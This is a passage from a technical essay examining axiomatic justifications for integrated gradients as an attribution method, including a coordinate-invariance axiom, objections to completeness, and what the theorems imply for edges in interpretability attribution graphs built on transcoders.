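The method must then be integrated gradients. In outline, the proof rescales and shifts the variables so that the baseline is (0, …, 0) and the input is (1, …, 1). The variables then equal one another at both the baseline and the input, so by symmetry they must move together in a straight line. By affine scale invariance, the result also holds in the original units.

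The curve of Lerma and Lucas fails at this last step. Rescaling x_1 so that its values double turns the input (0.5, 1) into (1, 1) and the function into 0.5 x_1 x_2. Their method then uses the straight line and attributes 0.25 to each variable, instead of the 0.27 and 0.23 it gave before.

The second premise rules out Shapley–Shubik by assumption, because that method averages many paths. Other theorems in the same work start from a larger class of methods and need more specific axioms.

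| Starting class | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Any method with a baseline | completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| Any method with a baseline, for analytic functions | completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |

Proportionality requires each input's credit to be proportional to its value when F depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For F = (x_1 + x_2)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients give 16 and 48, in the required ratio of 1 to 3, while Shapley–Shubik gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a model.

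Proportionality is more natural for edges into a neuron. A GELU neuron's output depends only on the sum of its incoming contributions, so proportionality divides the output in the same ratio as those contributions. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides it the same way.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if F never rises faster in x_i than G does in x_j, then x_i receives no more credit per unit of change under F than x_j does under G.

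Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single method is best for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey go further and say that each characterisation fixes both the class of methods and the path in advance. That is too strong for the theorems in the last two rows of the table, which derive the straight-line path instead of assuming it. But all of these theorems take the baseline as given.

### An axiom about coordinates

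Bushnaq and colleagues chose integrated gradients to compute the edges between layers, on the grounds that it is the only method with five particular properties. Apollo Research's companion post, *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, gives the argument. Four of the five properties are implementation invariance, completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity.

The fifth axiom is consistency under changes of coordinates. If we rotate the axes of a layer so that the first one points along the activation vector, the vector has only one nonzero coordinate, and the axiom requires that coordinate to receive all the credit. The motivation is that a hidden layer has no obviously correct set of axes, so any structure that matters should not depend on them.

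The proof sketch starts from Friedman's result that the first four axioms leave only averages of monotone paths. It then uses a function that exposes any path leaving the straight line. Leaving out a constant, and with a single direction perpendicular to the activation vector, the function is

F = p × exp(−z q²)

Here p is the distance along the activation vector, q is the distance away from it, and z is a positive constant. On the straight line, q is zero and F equals p. Away from the line, F rises more slowly with p, so a path that leaves the line attributes less than the full change in F to p. By completeness, the remainder goes to q, which violates the axiom.

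For example, let the activations be (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) and z = 1. The activation vector has length 1.41, so F rises from 0 to 1.41. A path that raises the first activation and then the second gives about 1.21 to p and 0.20 to q.

In more than two dimensions, a single perpendicular direction can get negative credit, although the post assumes otherwise. The argument still works, because the total credit for the perpendicular directions is positive on every monotone path that leaves the line, and it stays positive when several such paths are averaged.

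The sketch also relies on the 2017 reading of Friedman, so it needs non-decreasing positivity as an extra premise. More importantly, the axiom as worded does not exclude the methods it is meant to exclude. Suppose a researcher rotates the axes and then applies Shapley–Shubik in the new coordinates. The activation vector is now (1.41, 0) and only the first coordinate differs from the baseline, so that coordinate gets all the credit. Every monotone path method passes this test, because a coordinate that starts and ends at zero can't change without reversing direction.

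The proof works only if the path is the same curve in activation space whichever axes describe it, which is a stronger requirement than the stated axiom. This requirement is reasonable when the axes are arbitrary, but it rules out by assumption any method whose path follows particular axes.

### Whether the axiom suits a feature dictionary

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so a change of axes can turn its activations into features. A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the axiom could refer to either of two spaces.

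The axes of the residual stream may well be arbitrary, but they don't determine which features get credit. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has three features with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (1, 1) could come from activations of 1 and 1 on the first two features, or from an activation of about 1.41 on the third alone. The encoder determines which of these explanations is used.

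The axes of feature-activation space are not arbitrary, because training sets them so that few features are active at once, and because each threshold applies to a single feature. Rotating the space would combine, for example, the "Digital" and "Analytics" features into one direction that receives all the credit. The axiom requires consistent results in the rotated basis too, even though a graph drawn in it would not be useful to readers.

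In the discussion below the post, its authors acknowledge this problem. They say that the relevant direction on a single input is always trivially the activation vector itself, and that treating each such vector as a feature would be nonsense.

The axiom fits the other sources in an attribution graph better. Embedding and error nodes each hold a whole vector, and the graph gives that vector one edge rather than one per coordinate. Rotating the residual stream therefore leaves these edges unchanged.

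### Objections to the premises

A commenter on the post argued, without much confidence, that attributions do not need to satisfy completeness. The commenter saw no sensible way to achieve it, either for neural networks or for attribution in general, such as in decision-making. The authors' side replied by asking whether the same doubt applies to Shapley values in ordinary games, and argued that numbers without some fixed total hardly count as attributions.

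The objection matters because completeness is the only one of these axioms that excludes leave-one-out, with the removed variable set to its baseline value. Leave-one-out satisfies linearity, symmetry, both sensitivity axioms, implementation invariance, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. In the first example, removing either number lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1 and the total is 2. This violates completeness, but it is the right answer for a researcher who wants to know what happens when a single component fails. Leave-one-out is also the measure with which integrated gradients agreed poorly on BERT.

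Completeness is a reasonable requirement when a researcher plans to add credits together, for example to find the share of a supernode or to trace credit back to the prompt. It is a poor requirement for predicting the effect of a single intervention.

The same commenter saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, whether the baseline is zero or an average. Nobody in the discussion answered this directly. One answer is that a gradient taken only at the input misses saturation, as with 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the useful slope lies nearer the baseline. But removing the variable also avoids this problem, and it requires no derivatives. The points on a straight line between two activation vectors may also be states the network never enters, a complaint Sundararajan and colleagues made about Shapley–Shubik.

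Another comment asked whether integrated gradients are simply slower than ablation. They are slower for a single interaction. A reply from the authors' side said that covering all pairs of features between two layers of width d takes about d² forward passes with ablation, but only a number of backward passes proportional to d with integrated gradients. The d² figure is correct if the researcher measures how each separate edge affects the loss. Measuring only how the next layer responds takes one forward pass per removed source feature, because each pass shows the change in every target.

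The last difficulty, which the authors raise themselves, is that the root mean square they use to combine edges over a dataset violates completeness. They first tried attributing a measure of a whole function's size, but found cases where positive and negative credits cancelled. A plain average would preserve completeness. Suppose two sources contribute 3 and 1 to a target on one input, and −3 and 1 on another. The target changes by 4 and −2, an average of 1, and the average edges, 0 and 1, add up to the same amount. The root mean squares of the edges are 3 and 1. Their sum is 4, which equals neither the target's average change nor the root mean square of its changes, about 3.2.

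One commenter suggested explaining individual inputs instead, because averages discard what is particular to each one. The authors answered that they needed only the strength of each interaction to find modules, and that features have to recur across many inputs to mean anything. Attribution graphs partly meet both concerns, because the dictionary is learned from many texts, while each graph explains one prompt and keeps its exact sums.

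### What the theorems settle for attribution graphs

The choice of path does not affect the attribution for a single edge. The target's preactivation is h = (sum over s of w_s a_s) + B, so its gradient with respect to a_s is w_s everywhere. The integral along any path, monotone or not, is therefore w_s (a_s − a⁰_s).

Linearity, sensitivity (b) and completeness are enough to prove this without mentioning paths. By linearity, the attributions for h are a weighted sum of the attributions for each a_s as a separate function, plus those for the constant B. For each of these functions, sensitivity (b) assigns zero to every source the function does not depend on. Completeness then assigns a_s its whole change, a_s − a⁰_s. The proof does not use symmetry, affine scale invariance or the coordinate axiom. Someone who rejects completeness gets the same edge by removing the source, since all these methods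 agree on linear functions.

The path matters again when credit passes through a threshold. In the running example, the main source contributes 2.8 to a target and the others contribute 0.2. The target has a threshold of 1 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a logit. If the main source turns on first, it gets 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4. If the others go first, they leave the target inactive and get nothing, so the main source gets all 1.5. Shapley–Shubik gives it the average, 1.45. The repaired theorems do not single out one of these figures, because they cover ReLUs and analytic functions, whereas a JumpReLU with a positive threshold is discontinuous.

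The theorems also leave open the larger choices of variables, function and baseline, which must be made before the theorems can apply. In an attribution graph, the dictionary supplies the variables, the decision to freeze attention and normalisation determines the function, and the researcher picks the baseline. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline.
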